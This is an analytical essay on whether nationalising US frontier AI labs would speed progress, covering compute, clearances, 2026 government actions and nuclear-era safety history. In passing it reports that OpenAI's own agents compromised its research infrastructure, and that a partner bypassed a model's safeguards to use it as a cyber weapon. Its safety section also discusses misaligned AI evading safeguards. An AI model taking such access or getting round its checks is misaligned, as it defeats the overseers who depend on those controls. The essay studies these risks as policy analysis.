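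But customers pay for the next generation of chips. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion by May. By the third quarter Anthropic was spending about $40 billion a year on compute, and OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If both trends continued for another year, the two companies would together spend about $310 billion a year, more than an Apollo-sized budget.

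A secret project that withdrew its models from sale would lose this revenue and probably most of the investors who expect it to grow. With no customers to serve, it would need less compute, but even half of $310 billion is a large sum for Congress to approve every year. Without that money, the project would gain several months at first and then fall behind where the companies would have been.

Shorter restrictions do much less damage. At its May revenue, Anthropic would have lost almost $4 billion from a month without any sales, slightly more than a month of its compute spending in the third quarter. Holding back one new model for 30 days would cost far less, because customers could keep using the old ones. Pre-release testing is therefore unlikely to slow the growth of compute much, unless investors come to expect long or unpredictable bans.

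### Trial runs and duplicated work

Developers can't go straight to a model 500 times as large as their last one. They first train smaller models to find out which methods still work at larger scale, and each result affects the next attempt. Berg and Ho acknowledge this and suggest it may partly explain why GPT-4.5 took OpenAI longer than expected. A 500-fold increase takes between four and five fourfold steps. If each step needed 100 days of training and another 100 of preparation, the steps would take about two and a half years, which was all the time between Berg and Ho's article and the end of 2027. Pooling the five laboratories is easier in this respect, because 3.5 times as much compute is only about one ordinary step.

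Merging the laboratories would also stop them from running the same experiments separately. This could save a lot of compute, since Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. But some repeated experiments are useful because they can catch another team's mistakes, and managers can't easily tell beforehand which ones are redundant.

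A merged project could keep some of the variety that rival laboratories provide by reserving part of its compute for teams that disagree with the main plan. If it reserved a third, the main effort would have 2.3 times OpenAI's compute instead of 3.5 times. If methods improved at the rate assumed earlier, its gain would fall from six months to four. That loss is small compared with the years DARPA spent on expert systems.

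## What would security rules and coercion cost in staff and working speed?

A government can take over data centres much more easily than it can keep the people who know how to use them. Researchers can resign, and many at American AI companies could not get a security clearance because they are not American citizens. Those who remained would work under rules that slow down ordinary tasks. Losing staff and working more slowly would use up part of the six to ten months that pooling compute might gain, and some of these effects would last as long as the controls did.

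### Waiting for clearance

A security clearance is official permission to see classified information, and normally only citizens can get one. In mid-2026 an initial Top Secret clearance for a private contractor's employee took 243 days on average, according to the trade site ClearanceJobs. Investigators spent 97 of those days examining the applicant's past, and officials then took another 126 days to reach a decision. Faster investigations alone would therefore remove less than half of the wait.

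The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting, publishes lower figures, partly because its traditional method leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. The last three rows of the table come from its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

| Days from start to decision | Top Secret and other high-risk posts | Secret and other moderate-risk posts |
|---|---|---|
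| Contractor staff, average of all cases, mid-2026 | 243 | 197 |
| Whole government, fastest 90 per cent, January to March 2026 | 148 | 85 |
| Official target | 75 | 40 |
| Preliminary decision, April to June 2026 | 24 | 11 |

A preliminary decision lets someone start work while the full investigation continues. About 80 per cent of people start this way, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though only about half of the agencies supplied data. But starting work doesn't necessarily bring access to classified information, and a researcher without access to the model can't help much.

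None of these numbers is very reliable. The backlog of investigations in mid-2026 was 121,000 cases according to the council's main report, but more than 152,000 according to its supplement. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found inaccurate and incomplete statistics in the clearance reporting for 2024.

The faster a company grows, the more the wait for clearance matters. If a laboratory doubles its staff every year and each new hire waits 243 days, 37 per cent of its staff are waiting at any given time. A 24-day wait would reduce that share to under 5 per cent. A laboratory that grows by a fifth each year would have 11 per cent of its staff waiting even if each wait lasted 243 days. The government would also have to clear existing staff, but it would almost certainly let them keep working in the meantime, because otherwise the work would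 stop for months.

AI may shorten the clearance process. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (2026), DiMolfetta quotes an official who wants AI to make many small decisions and pass the results to a person. Agencies were still waiting for most of that benefit in the autumn. DiMolfetta's *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance* (2026) describes the queue at the government's cybersecurity agency in September.

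### Staff from abroad

As many as 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading AI companies were born abroad, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. They conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks most engineers out of their own company's best models. That probably overstates the effect, because many people born abroad have since become American citizens.

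The number of people affected depends on the kind of rule. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that export controls on model weights would affect only employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. A clearance requirement would exclude permanent residents too. Strict vetting could also exclude some citizens, such as those with close family in China. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (Tschirhart and Stockton, 2025) warns that a large fraction of the people a national project would want might never pass vetting, because nearly half of top researchers are originally from China. That figure probably describes researchers worldwide, so the share in American companies should be lower.

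A rough calculation suggests that the slowdown depends heavily on how many jobs require a clearance. Suppose that 60 per cent of a company's researchers were born abroad and half of those are now citizens, so 30 per cent of all its researchers can't get a clearance. Suppose also that research speed rises with the square root of the number of researchers, because they share a fixed amount of compute and some of their work overlaps. If the government requires clearances for everyone, speed falls to 84 per cent of its previous level. If it requires them for only a tenth of the jobs, and the company loses 30 per cent of the people in those jobs, speed falls to about 98 per cent. The calculation treats researchers as interchangeable, so it understates the loss if some of those who leave are irreplaceable.

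### Sealed rooms and separate networks

Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, sort protection for AI models into five levels. The highest should stop the best state espionage groups, which can have more than 1,000 staff. Sella Nevo, who led that work, told Tschirhart and Stockton that a national project would need this highest level. The project's most sensitive computers would have no connection to the outside world. Guards would control the doors, staff would leave phones and USB drives outside, and engineers would check the hardware for hidden flaws. Two people would probably have to approve any sensitive action, a rule the NSA adopted after Edward Snowden leaked its secrets.

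On a sealed network, researchers and AI agents can't use outside papers or software unless someone brings them in. Tschirhart and Stockton don't estimate how much this would slow work. Nevo expects only small groups to face the strictest rules, because most work in the labs doesn't require direct access to the full weights. Some safety work does require it, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

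Better hardware could reduce the burden on staff, because fewer people would have to work in a sealed room if a device protected the model's weights well enough. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field should do first. Their top ten priorities include a tamper-resistant module to hold the weights, and they also want public money for protections that no single company could justify commercially.

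The best measurement of the effect of such restrictions comes from OpenAI, which imposed some on itself. In July 2026, the company found that its AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), it paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On August 7, early evidence suggested that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, so OpenAI moved all work on Astra to more secure environments. In the following week, the compute researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. The compute they used for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the decline.

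These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute and that total use fell by only about 2 per cent. But compute moved to other work doesn't necessarily produce as much progress. If that work contributed nothing to Astra, a week at 41 per cent of the usual compute set the model back about four days. The actual loss was probably somewhere between these two estimates. A national project's restrictions would also last much longer than a few weeks. And OpenAI was protecting itself mainly against its own agents, so no staff had to stop work while they waited for a clearance.

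### How coercion could cost a company its lead

Much of the most valuable knowledge in an AI company is tacit, meaning it is held by people and teams and not written down. jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, describes what might happen to this knowledge in an invented conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon first gets an existing model on its own terms, but competitors have better models within three months. It then gets Anthropic's newest model, which refuses some military tasks because of how Anthropic trained it. Finally, the Pentagon forces Anthropic to train a version without those refusals.

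Anthropic delivers that version but takes twice as long as usual. Employees stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves. Three or four senior people leave within a month, probably beginning with alignment researchers, and managers have to reorganise their teams. Investors fear that the state could seize what they paid for, so Anthropic struggles to raise money for computers it has already ordered. The government rescues the company in exchange for board seats and more classified work, which divides the staff by security clearance. Customers gradually leave, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

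Each of these steps is plausible, but the full collapse requires all of them. If there are six steps and each has a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of a full collapse is about 12 per cent. A company could still lose a lot of speed in the first two or three steps.

The best real evidence in jhallard's essay is Meta, which hired leading researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars but still had not caught up with those companies in early 2026. If Meta couldn't build a working team with that much money and compute, a government agency would probably find it at least as hard.

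The story also depends on researchers having somewhere else to go. California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, so today they can move to a competitor. A single national project would leave them no domestic competitor to join, so some would stay in their jobs. Others would move abroad or stop working, and many of the most important researchers are rich enough to do so. Dean Ball, a policy researcher whom Tschirhart and Stockton interviewed, thought top engineers would join a start-up rather than live on a remote government site.

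### Would a merger itself slow research?

Some critics think that centralisation would slow capabilities drastically even if nobody resigned. One compares AI with nuclear fusion. In the 1960s, many groups were working on different projects and learning quickly. Funding then went mostly to one reactor design, the tokamak, and progress became very slow. The critic doesn't see the Manhattan Project as a counterexample, because there was almost nothing to centralise when it began.

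Others reply that fusion became centralised because it was hard. Today's fusion start-ups depend on better magnets, materials and electronics, which teams in the 1960s would have lacked however many had competed. The critic answers that these advances mainly made the same tokamak strategy affordable for private companies. Much better designs may exist that nobody found, because the tokamak's supporters won most of the funding for half a century, but there is no way to check this. The breakup of the Bell System is better evidence that centralisation slows invention, though it implies only a modest slowdown, with a pace multiplier of about 0.84.

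Slower work could cancel the time that a merger saves by pooling compute. If pooling saves eight months on a capability that is four years away, the whole gain disappears when the merged project works at 0.83 times the normal pace. For a capability two years away, the pace would have to fall to 0.67 times normal to cancel the same eight months. A merger is therefore much more likely to speed up the next model or two than capabilities further off.

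### What happened in 2026

The American interventions of 2026 give the first direct evidence about coercion. In February the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions on how the military could use Claude. It threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act and then designated the company a supply chain risk, which endangered Anthropic's business with the military. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work at about the same time. In August, Anthropic and the government were still fighting over the designation in court.

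Investors and customers did not react as they do in jhallard's scenario. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, during the worst of the dispute. But the Pentagon never forced Anthropic to retrain a model, the step that starts the slowdown in that scenario.

The draft executive order on early access to new models gave officials 90 days with each model. The White House called off the signing ceremony hours beforehand, after calls from its former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, Lawfare reported. The most prominent public objection was that the order would slow American developers in their race with China. Twelve days after the cancellation, on June 2, Trump signed a version that gave officials 30 days. The public may have to wait longer than that, because companies usually give a model to trusted partners between the review and the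 general release, as the law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains.

On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably identify its users' nationalities, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. They returned on July 1. Sacks said a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards well enough to use it as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the partner had found a narrow flaw and only minor vulnerabilities.

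In the meantime, OpenAI had planned a general launch of GPT-5.6, but on June 26 it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a general launch. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), written between those two dates, warned that such restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and quoted OpenAI's objection to making this kind of process "the long-term default".

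| Date in 2026 | Action | What it held up | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Supply-chain-risk designation | Anthropic's military business | Still in court in August |
| June 2 | Order on early access | Release of new frontier models | Up to 30 days, plus any partner phase |
| June 12 | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Public access, and use by Anthropic's foreign staff | 19 days |
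| June 26 | Limited release of GPT-5.6 | General release | At least 12 days |

Only the export controls directly interfered with research, and even they probably slowed it only a little. If 40 per cent of Anthropic's researchers were foreign nationals, and going back to an older Claude model made them 20 per cent less productive, the company would have lost about a day and a half of research over 19 days. Rozenshtein noted at the time that the order might lock out some of the people needed to fix the flaw.

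It is less clear whether anyone left. Rozenshtein doesn't mention resignations, and neither do Graylin and Rosenwasser, but they all wrote within three weeks of the order, and an unhappy researcher may take months to find another job. Rozenshtein was more worried about recruitment, because a lasting ban would make it very hard for American companies to attract foreign researchers.

In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked first. A ranking can't reveal a slowdown that affects every company equally, but Epoch AI also found that the model scored above the earlier trend on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. So there was no visible lasting slowdown. This is only weak evidence about stronger controls, because the interventions were brief and mild and did not require researchers to get clearances, move to a guarded site or work on a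 sealed network.

Uncertainty could cost more than the delays did. In October, when Lawfare published Conner's analysis of what he calls de facto licensing, it was still unclear whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Companies order chips and plan launches long in advance, so investors may demand a higher return if officials can withdraw a product at short notice.

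The June order also damaged foreign customers' trust, which Graylin and Rosenwasser expect to be difficult to repair. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download and advertised that no border could cut off access. Z.ai had already built the model, so the order helped its marketing rather than its research. If enough customers switch, American companies will have less money for compute, but that effect would take much longer to appear than the five months between the order and Fable 5.2.

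### Can AI do the work of missing staff?

According to jhallard, government pressure would break a laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers. A laboratory run by 15 executives, with most of its research automated, would be more like an ordinary defence contractor, because AI agents don't resign or need visas. A government that wants control could wait until the companies need fewer people, though jhallard doubts that politicians will be so patient.

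Automation had gone quite far by late 2026. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human researchers. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. OpenAI's follow-up report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that in October agents completed without help 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from about $600 in August. The heaviest users spent $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

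Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but failed 75 per cent of the time at writing the complex code that runs finished models. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the first half of the year. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people still chose which ideas to pursue. The researchers who make those choices well are probably the ones a government would least want to lose.

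The earlier calculation gives a rough estimate of how much this helps. If an agent's workday is worth a quarter of a person's, 3.1 agents per researcher add the equivalent of 0.78 people. Losing 30 per cent of the researchers then removes only 17 per cent of the total labour, and speed falls to 0.91 times its previous level instead of 0.84. But this assumes that the remaining researchers can take over the agents their colleagues were directing. If they can't, the agents' output also falls by 30 per cent, and automation doesn't soften the loss. The effect in 2026 was probably between these two cases. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, and if it succeeds, losing staff should matter much less.

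Automation also makes some government rules more disruptive. Losing access to the newest model was an inconvenience when people did nearly all the research, but now it means losing a large part of the workforce. Even being a few weeks behind on coding tools can hurt. jhallard cites reports that staff at Elon Musk's xAI were using Claude to write software until Anthropic cut them off. A review before public release avoids this problem as long as the company can use the model internally while it waits. An order like the one of June 12 doesn't. If agents were doing most of the research, foreign staff who went 19 days without the best model could lose most of that working time, and so could the teams that depend on them.

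## How much effort did past security programmes give to safety?

Nobody seems to have recorded what fraction of the work on the atomic bomb went on safety. The same is true of most security programmes, partly because safety is mixed in with ordinary engineering. A thicker reactor vessel or a better switch is both a design choice and a safety measure. For most of these programmes we can compare only dates and outcomes, and outcomes can mislead because a careless programme may avoid accidents by luck.

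### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In July 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a few theorists at Berkeley to study how an atomic bomb would work. One of them, Edward Teller, wondered whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to warn Arthur Compton, who ran the physics research from Chicago. Hans Bethe checked Teller's figures and soon found unjustified assumptions in them.

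The reaction can spread through the air only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air radiates it away. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared these two rates in a secret report dated August 1946, a year after the first test. They made pessimistic assumptions about how easily nitrogen fuses, and still found that radiation losses exceeded the energy from fusion at every temperature. But they called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

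A handful of physicists worked on the question, on and off, in a project that employed 125,000 people at its peak. Everyone who reviewed their answer worked for the project, and outsiders could not check it until the 1970s. The answer was right. But in 1954, physicists from the same laboratory assumed that one form of lithium would contribute little to a hydrogen bomb test. The explosion was equivalent to 15 million tonnes of TNT rather than the expected 6 million or so, and its fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

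The project took a more ordinary risk in December 1942, when it ran its first reactor under the stands of a Chicago sports ground. General Groves had tried to keep the experiment out of the city, according to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a page on the website of the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But a strike had delayed the building planned outside Chicago, and Enrico Fermi convinced Compton that he could control the reaction. Compton approved the plan without asking the university's president, so a few insiders accepted the risk on behalf of the city's more than three million people.

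### How long did safer nuclear weapons take?

Crews kept the nuclear core of early American bombs separate and inserted it shortly before use. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) begins with these "separables". The sealed weapons that replaced them in the 1950s were ready to use at once, but their plutonium always sat next to high explosive.

From 1950 to 1968 the armed forces had 31 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and a single switch prevented one of its hydrogen bombs from exploding. In crashes at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and Thule, Greenland, in 1968, the conventional explosives in several bombs went off and scattered plutonium.

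Those crashes caused no nuclear explosion because the bombs were "one-point safe". The explosive around a bomb's core has to go off at several points at once to squeeze the core evenly. If the explosive goes off at only one point, as in a crash, it should just blow the bomb apart. Until 1968 the acceptable risk of failure varied from weapon to weapon. That year Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee with the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), set a common limit. It required that, after a detonation at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT be no more than one in a million.

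Walske also set limits for electrical faults. Stevens (2001) explains the arithmetic behind them in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*. An earlier rule had allowed a one in a million chance of an accidental nuclear explosion, but left unclear whether this applied to each weapon, each year or the whole stockpile. If it applied to each of about 10,000 weapons, the chance across the stockpile was roughly 1 in 100. Walske therefore allowed one in a billion for each weapon over its lifetime in normal conditions, or about 1 in 100,000 for the stockpile, and one in a million for each accident involving a weapon. His letter added that he expected no increase in development time or cost, so the stricter standard brought no extra resources.

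In 1968 Sandia, the weapons laboratory that AT&T managed, created a nuclear safety department and put Stevens in charge. He recalls asking for about six specialists and two years of funding, and offering to disband the group if it didn't make weapons many times safer. The group's size doesn't measure how much of Sandia's effort went to safety, because Stevens left responsibility for safety with the engineers who designed each weapon.

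The group found that circuit boards char in a fire and begin to conduct electricity, so nobody could predict where the current would go. Even a simplified test circuit, which they described as an electric stove to avoid classification, could fail in too many ways to analyse. The group therefore stopped trying to predict every fault and looked for a design that would fail predictably.

Their design puts the parts that can set off the bomb behind a barrier. Power can enter only through two "strong links", switches that an accident is very unlikely to close. One needs a coded signal from the operator, and the other needs the motion of a real flight. The barrier also encloses a "weak link", a part such as a capacitor that the bomb needs to work. In a fire, the weak link fails before the strong links do, so the bomb can no longer go off. Tests suggested that a strong link would fail in fewer than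 one accident in a thousand, so two independent ones would fail together in fewer than one in a million.

Getting this design into the stockpile took far longer than inventing it. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), by a panel of three physicists led by Sidney Drell, reports that Sandia had developed the design by 1972 and that the first bomb to use it entered the stockpile in 1977. By 1990, only 52 per cent of weapons had it. A less sensitive explosive, which is much less likely to go off in a crash, entered service in 1979 and was in 25 per cent of weapons by 1990.

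New weapons were much easier to fix than old ones. When Sandia's tests exposed a flaw in a new weapon, factories had made only about five, and Sandia immediately pressed for a halt to production and a recall. The military already had the older weapons. In 1974 a Sandia vice president, Glenn Fowler, wrote to Washington to recommend modifying or retiring several types of bomb and missile warhead. Officials responded mainly by ordering more studies.

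Modifying the Air Force's two most common bombs would have cost about $360 million. If that estimate was in mid-1970s money, it was roughly a third of an average year's nuclear weapons budget, or 3 per cent of each year's budget if spread over ten years. Modifications to one of the bombs began in 1984 and stopped a year later when the money ran out. The Drell panel found that the programme for improving old weapons had given priority to producing new ones.

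Safety measures could also reduce a weapon's performance. In 1983 the Navy's new Trident II missile got the more sensitive explosive because the safer kind was heavier. Using the safer kind would have meant giving up one warhead in eight, about a tenth of the missile's range, or some of each warhead's power.

Military leaders also resisted electronic locks, which stop a weapon from working without a code. Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962, but the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, held out for almost twenty years. Torges (2026) argues in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that commanders have good reason to adopt safeguards that protect their control but often resist ones that constrain them. The locks protected the president's control and constrained the officers who held the weapons.

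Supporting the locks could be risky for a scientist's work. Stevens recalls that Marv Gustavson, from the Livermore weapons laboratory, could not get clearance for a NATO trip, and that people openly said this was because he supported better controls. A government that vets AI researchers could likewise deny clearance to those who criticise it.

Giving a civilian a vote on the committees that reviewed weapon safety helped. The committees had to include minority opinions in their reports. Members submitted about 50 between 1960 and 1975, and over 90 per cent came from the only civilian with a vote, the Atomic Energy Commission's representative. In one case the civilian, Dick Shay, was alone in arguing that a knowledgeable crew member could tamper with the launch circuits of a Polaris missile. A demonstration supported him, and the Navy had to make changes costing millions of dollars.

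By 1990 the problem had become public. Energy officials told senators that all the weapons were now safe, but the directors of the weapons laboratories gave testimony that undercut this claim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990). A few weeks later the defence secretary removed one of the missiles causing concern from bombers on alert. The Drell panel reported that better computer models had shown a greater risk of accidental nuclear explosions in some warheads than experts had believed. It wanted independent "red teams" to attack each design and designers to be required to prove that a weapon was safe. In its briefing *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group, judges that the panel's concerns have mostly been resolved since then, partly because the United States retired older weapons.

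The outcomes look much better than this history would suggest. In *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, Kidder calls the nuclear safety record perfect, since no accident had produced a nuclear explosion in 45 years. But at Goldsboro, only one switch prevented such an explosion.

### Why did Naval Reactors do better?

The US Navy has run nuclear reactors for more than 7,000 reactor-years since 1955 without a reactor accident that harmed its crews or the public. Admiral Hyman Rickover led the programme, called Naval Reactors, from 1949 to 1982. He held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, so an admiral who wanted a ship sooner could not easily overrule him.

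Rickover interviewed every officer who applied to run a reactor, and trained crews on working reactors on land before they went to sea. His representatives at shipyards and contractors reported directly to him, and so did ships' commanders. He preferred proven designs with large safety margins, even when they made a submarine heavier. He made safety part of every engineer's job, so there is no meaningful figure for the share of staff who worked on safety.

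None of this made the programme slow at first. The first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea six years after Rickover took charge. The crews also had a strong reason to care about safety, because they slept near the reactor.

Other military reactor programmes had worse safety records than the American navy's. In January 1961 an experimental Army reactor in Idaho killed its three operators when one of them pulled a control rod too far out by hand. Rods had been sticking for months. Six months later a reactor cooling failure on the Soviet submarine K-19 killed eight men within weeks, and the Soviet navy later had several more fatal reactor accidents. These programmes also faced a powerful rival and worked in secret, so neither rivalry nor secrecy explains the American navy's record.

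Outside the reactor compartment, the US Navy was less careful until 1963, when the submarine *Thresher* sank with 129 people aboard. Investigators suspected a burst seawater pipe. The Navy then began SUBSAFE, a programme that requires documented proof that every part that keeps water out meets its standard. The Navy has since lost one submarine, the *Scorpion*, which did not have full SUBSAFE certification.

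### Hanford and the Atomic Energy Commission

Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington state, is the clearest case of a security programme putting speed before safety. Fuel from its reactors contained radioactive iodine, half of which decays every eight days. Leaving the fuel for another 40 days would have cut the iodine to about a thirtieth. But Los Alamos needed the plutonium, so in 1945 workers often processed fuel early. Hanford released about 555,000 curies of iodine that year, compared with roughly 20 from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

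Hanford had health specialists who measured radiation, and it later waited longer before processing the fuel. But in December 1949 it released about 8,000 curies in one night to test methods of detecting Soviet plutonium plants. The public did not learn of this until 1986. Hanford also stored liquid waste in single-walled steel tanks, dozens of which are thought to have leaked. The government expects the cleanup to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than the whole Manhattan Project, even allowing for inflation.

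From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety, and these two jobs often conflicted. In 1956 its own advisory committee on reactor safety wrote that there was not enough evidence that a planned reactor near Detroit would be safe. The AEC approved construction anyway and tried to keep the committee's letter from Congress. In 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

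In the early 1970s the AEC's head of reactor development, Milton Shaw, favoured a new type of reactor over safety research on the type that power companies were already building. Shaw had trained under Rickover, but Rickover's methods evidently did not carry over automatically. Hearings in 1972 and 1973 revealed that some of the AEC's own experts doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave civilian reactors a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

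The split did not cover the government's own bomb factories. Hanford and similar plants went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, which both ran them and judged their safety. Congress created an outside safety board for them only in 1988, and the board can make recommendations but not give orders. The end of the AEC may also have harmed weapon safety. Gordon Moe, who led a 1988 review of the weapons programme, thought the AEC had stood up to the military more firmly than its successors.

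### What happened at NASA?

Schedule pressure can weaken safety in a civilian programme too, as it did at NASA. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts during a test in 1967, NASA redesigned the spacecraft and flew no crews for about 20 months, despite Kennedy's deadline. But by the 1980s it had promised frequent, cheap flights on the space shuttle. It flew nine in 1985 and hoped to reach 24 a year by 1990.

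Rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets had shown damage since the second flight, in 1981. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer advised against launching below 12°C. NASA managers objected, and the manufacturer's managers overruled their engineers. The next morning, at about 2°C, a seal failed and *Challenger* broke apart, killing all seven people aboard.

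The presidential inquiry into the accident titled one chapter "The Silent Safety Program". Nobody had asked safety staff to join the call with the engineers. According to figures published after the accident, NASA cut the staff who monitored safety and quality by 71 per cent between 1970 and 1986, while its whole workforce shrank by about 30 per cent. Their share of NASA's staff therefore fell by more than half. No figures are available to show how safety's share changed in the other programmes, and NASA's figures leave out contractors' staff.

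Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles. After the second loss, in 2003, investigators recommended an independent technical authority at NASA and cited Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE as models.

### When did safety get resources?

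Three conditions seem to have helped safety: operators could see accidents and near misses, technical experts had authority independent of the schedule, and leaders stayed long enough to answer for the results.

| Case | Visible failures | Independent technical authority | Long-serving leaders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere calculation | None to learn from | None outside the project | For the length of the war | Correct answer |
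| Nuclear weapons, 1968–1990 | Yes, but designers did not hear of many | Some, but weak over weapons already in service | At Sandia, less so in Washington | New weapons improved quickly, old ones slowly |
| Naval Reactors | Yes | Strong | Yes | No reactor accident |
| Hanford | Mostly hidden from the public | Weak | No | Lasting contamination |
| Civilian reactors under the AEC | Few | Advisers without a veto | Some | Congress split the agency |
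| Space shuttle | Yes | Weak | Few | Two shuttles lost |

Visible failures alone did not ensure that programmes improved safety. NASA could inspect damaged seals after each flight, but managers took each safe return as evidence that the damage was acceptable. Visible failures did help people who already had some authority. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* records that safety engineers prioritised aircraft weapons partly because of frequent incidents with one type of switch. By contrast, Bob Peurifoy, who directed weapon development at Sandia, said he had been unaware of many accidents because he lacked access to the reports.

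Independent authority seems to have mattered most, but the kind of independence varied. Rickover both built reactors and judged their safety, a combination that worked badly at the AEC. But he was independent of the fleet that wanted the ships, and he expected to still be in charge when problems appeared. Since 1982, directors of Naval Reactors have served eight-year terms. By contrast, the Drell panel found that the main civilian post for nuclear weapons had been empty or filled only temporarily for more than three years.

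How much a safety measure interfered with the mission may explain as much as any of these conditions. The atmosphere calculation took little effort, and a new bomb could include better switches from the start. Modifying old bombs competed with buying new ones, and waiting at Hanford delayed plutonium production. Naval Reactors is the main exception, since it accepted heavier designs for decades.

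These conclusions are tentative, because the conditions come from the same few cases that the table uses to test them and so were bound to fit fairly well. The Army's Idaho reactor is a slightly fairer test. Its operators knew about the sticking rods, but nobody with clear responsibility for safety stopped the work. This again suggests that noticing a problem doesn't help much unless someone has the authority to act on it.

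### Why AI safety is harder

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) lists safety among the aspects of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons that analysts have neglected. She points out that much of the harm from AI could come after release, through malicious use. Millions of people can use a public model, whereas someone who wants to misuse a bomb must first obtain one. Ord (2022) likewise treats the bomb's history as a source of hints about other technologies rather than a guide to follow closely.

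An even larger difference is that an AI system with the wrong aims might look for a way round its safeguards, whereas a bomb has no aims and neither does a fire that threatens its strong links. This undermines the arithmetic that made Sandia's design so convincing. Two safeguards that each fail once in a thousand times will fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent. If a system that gets past one has a 1 in 10 chance of getting past the other, they fail together once in 10,000 times, a hundred times as often.

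Weapon engineers also understood most of the ways a bomb could go wrong, such as fire, impact, lightning and sabotage, although the charred circuit boards and the later computer models show that they missed some. The Sandia engineer Jason Weaver says built-in safety features let designers claim risks as low as one in a billion with no nuclear tests and only limited tests of other kinds. This works because a part that melts at a known temperature will do so whether or not anyone is observing it. Alignment researchers have no similar physical property to rely on.

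## Would the state give alignment a larger share of effort than companies do?

Alignment research takes people and compute because researchers have to try many methods and test each one repeatedly. Whether a government would supply more of both than companies do depends partly on how much companies supply now, which they publish very little about.

### What companies spend on safety now

The best figure comes from Anthropic, where safety research used about 6 per cent of the compute spent on AI research and development in one week of July 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's disclosure, gives this figure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies disclose three things, including how they divide their compute.

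Anthropic called this figure conservative because it leaves out work that improves both safety and capabilities. It also leaves out classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for misuse. Safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so its share of staff could be higher than its share of compute.

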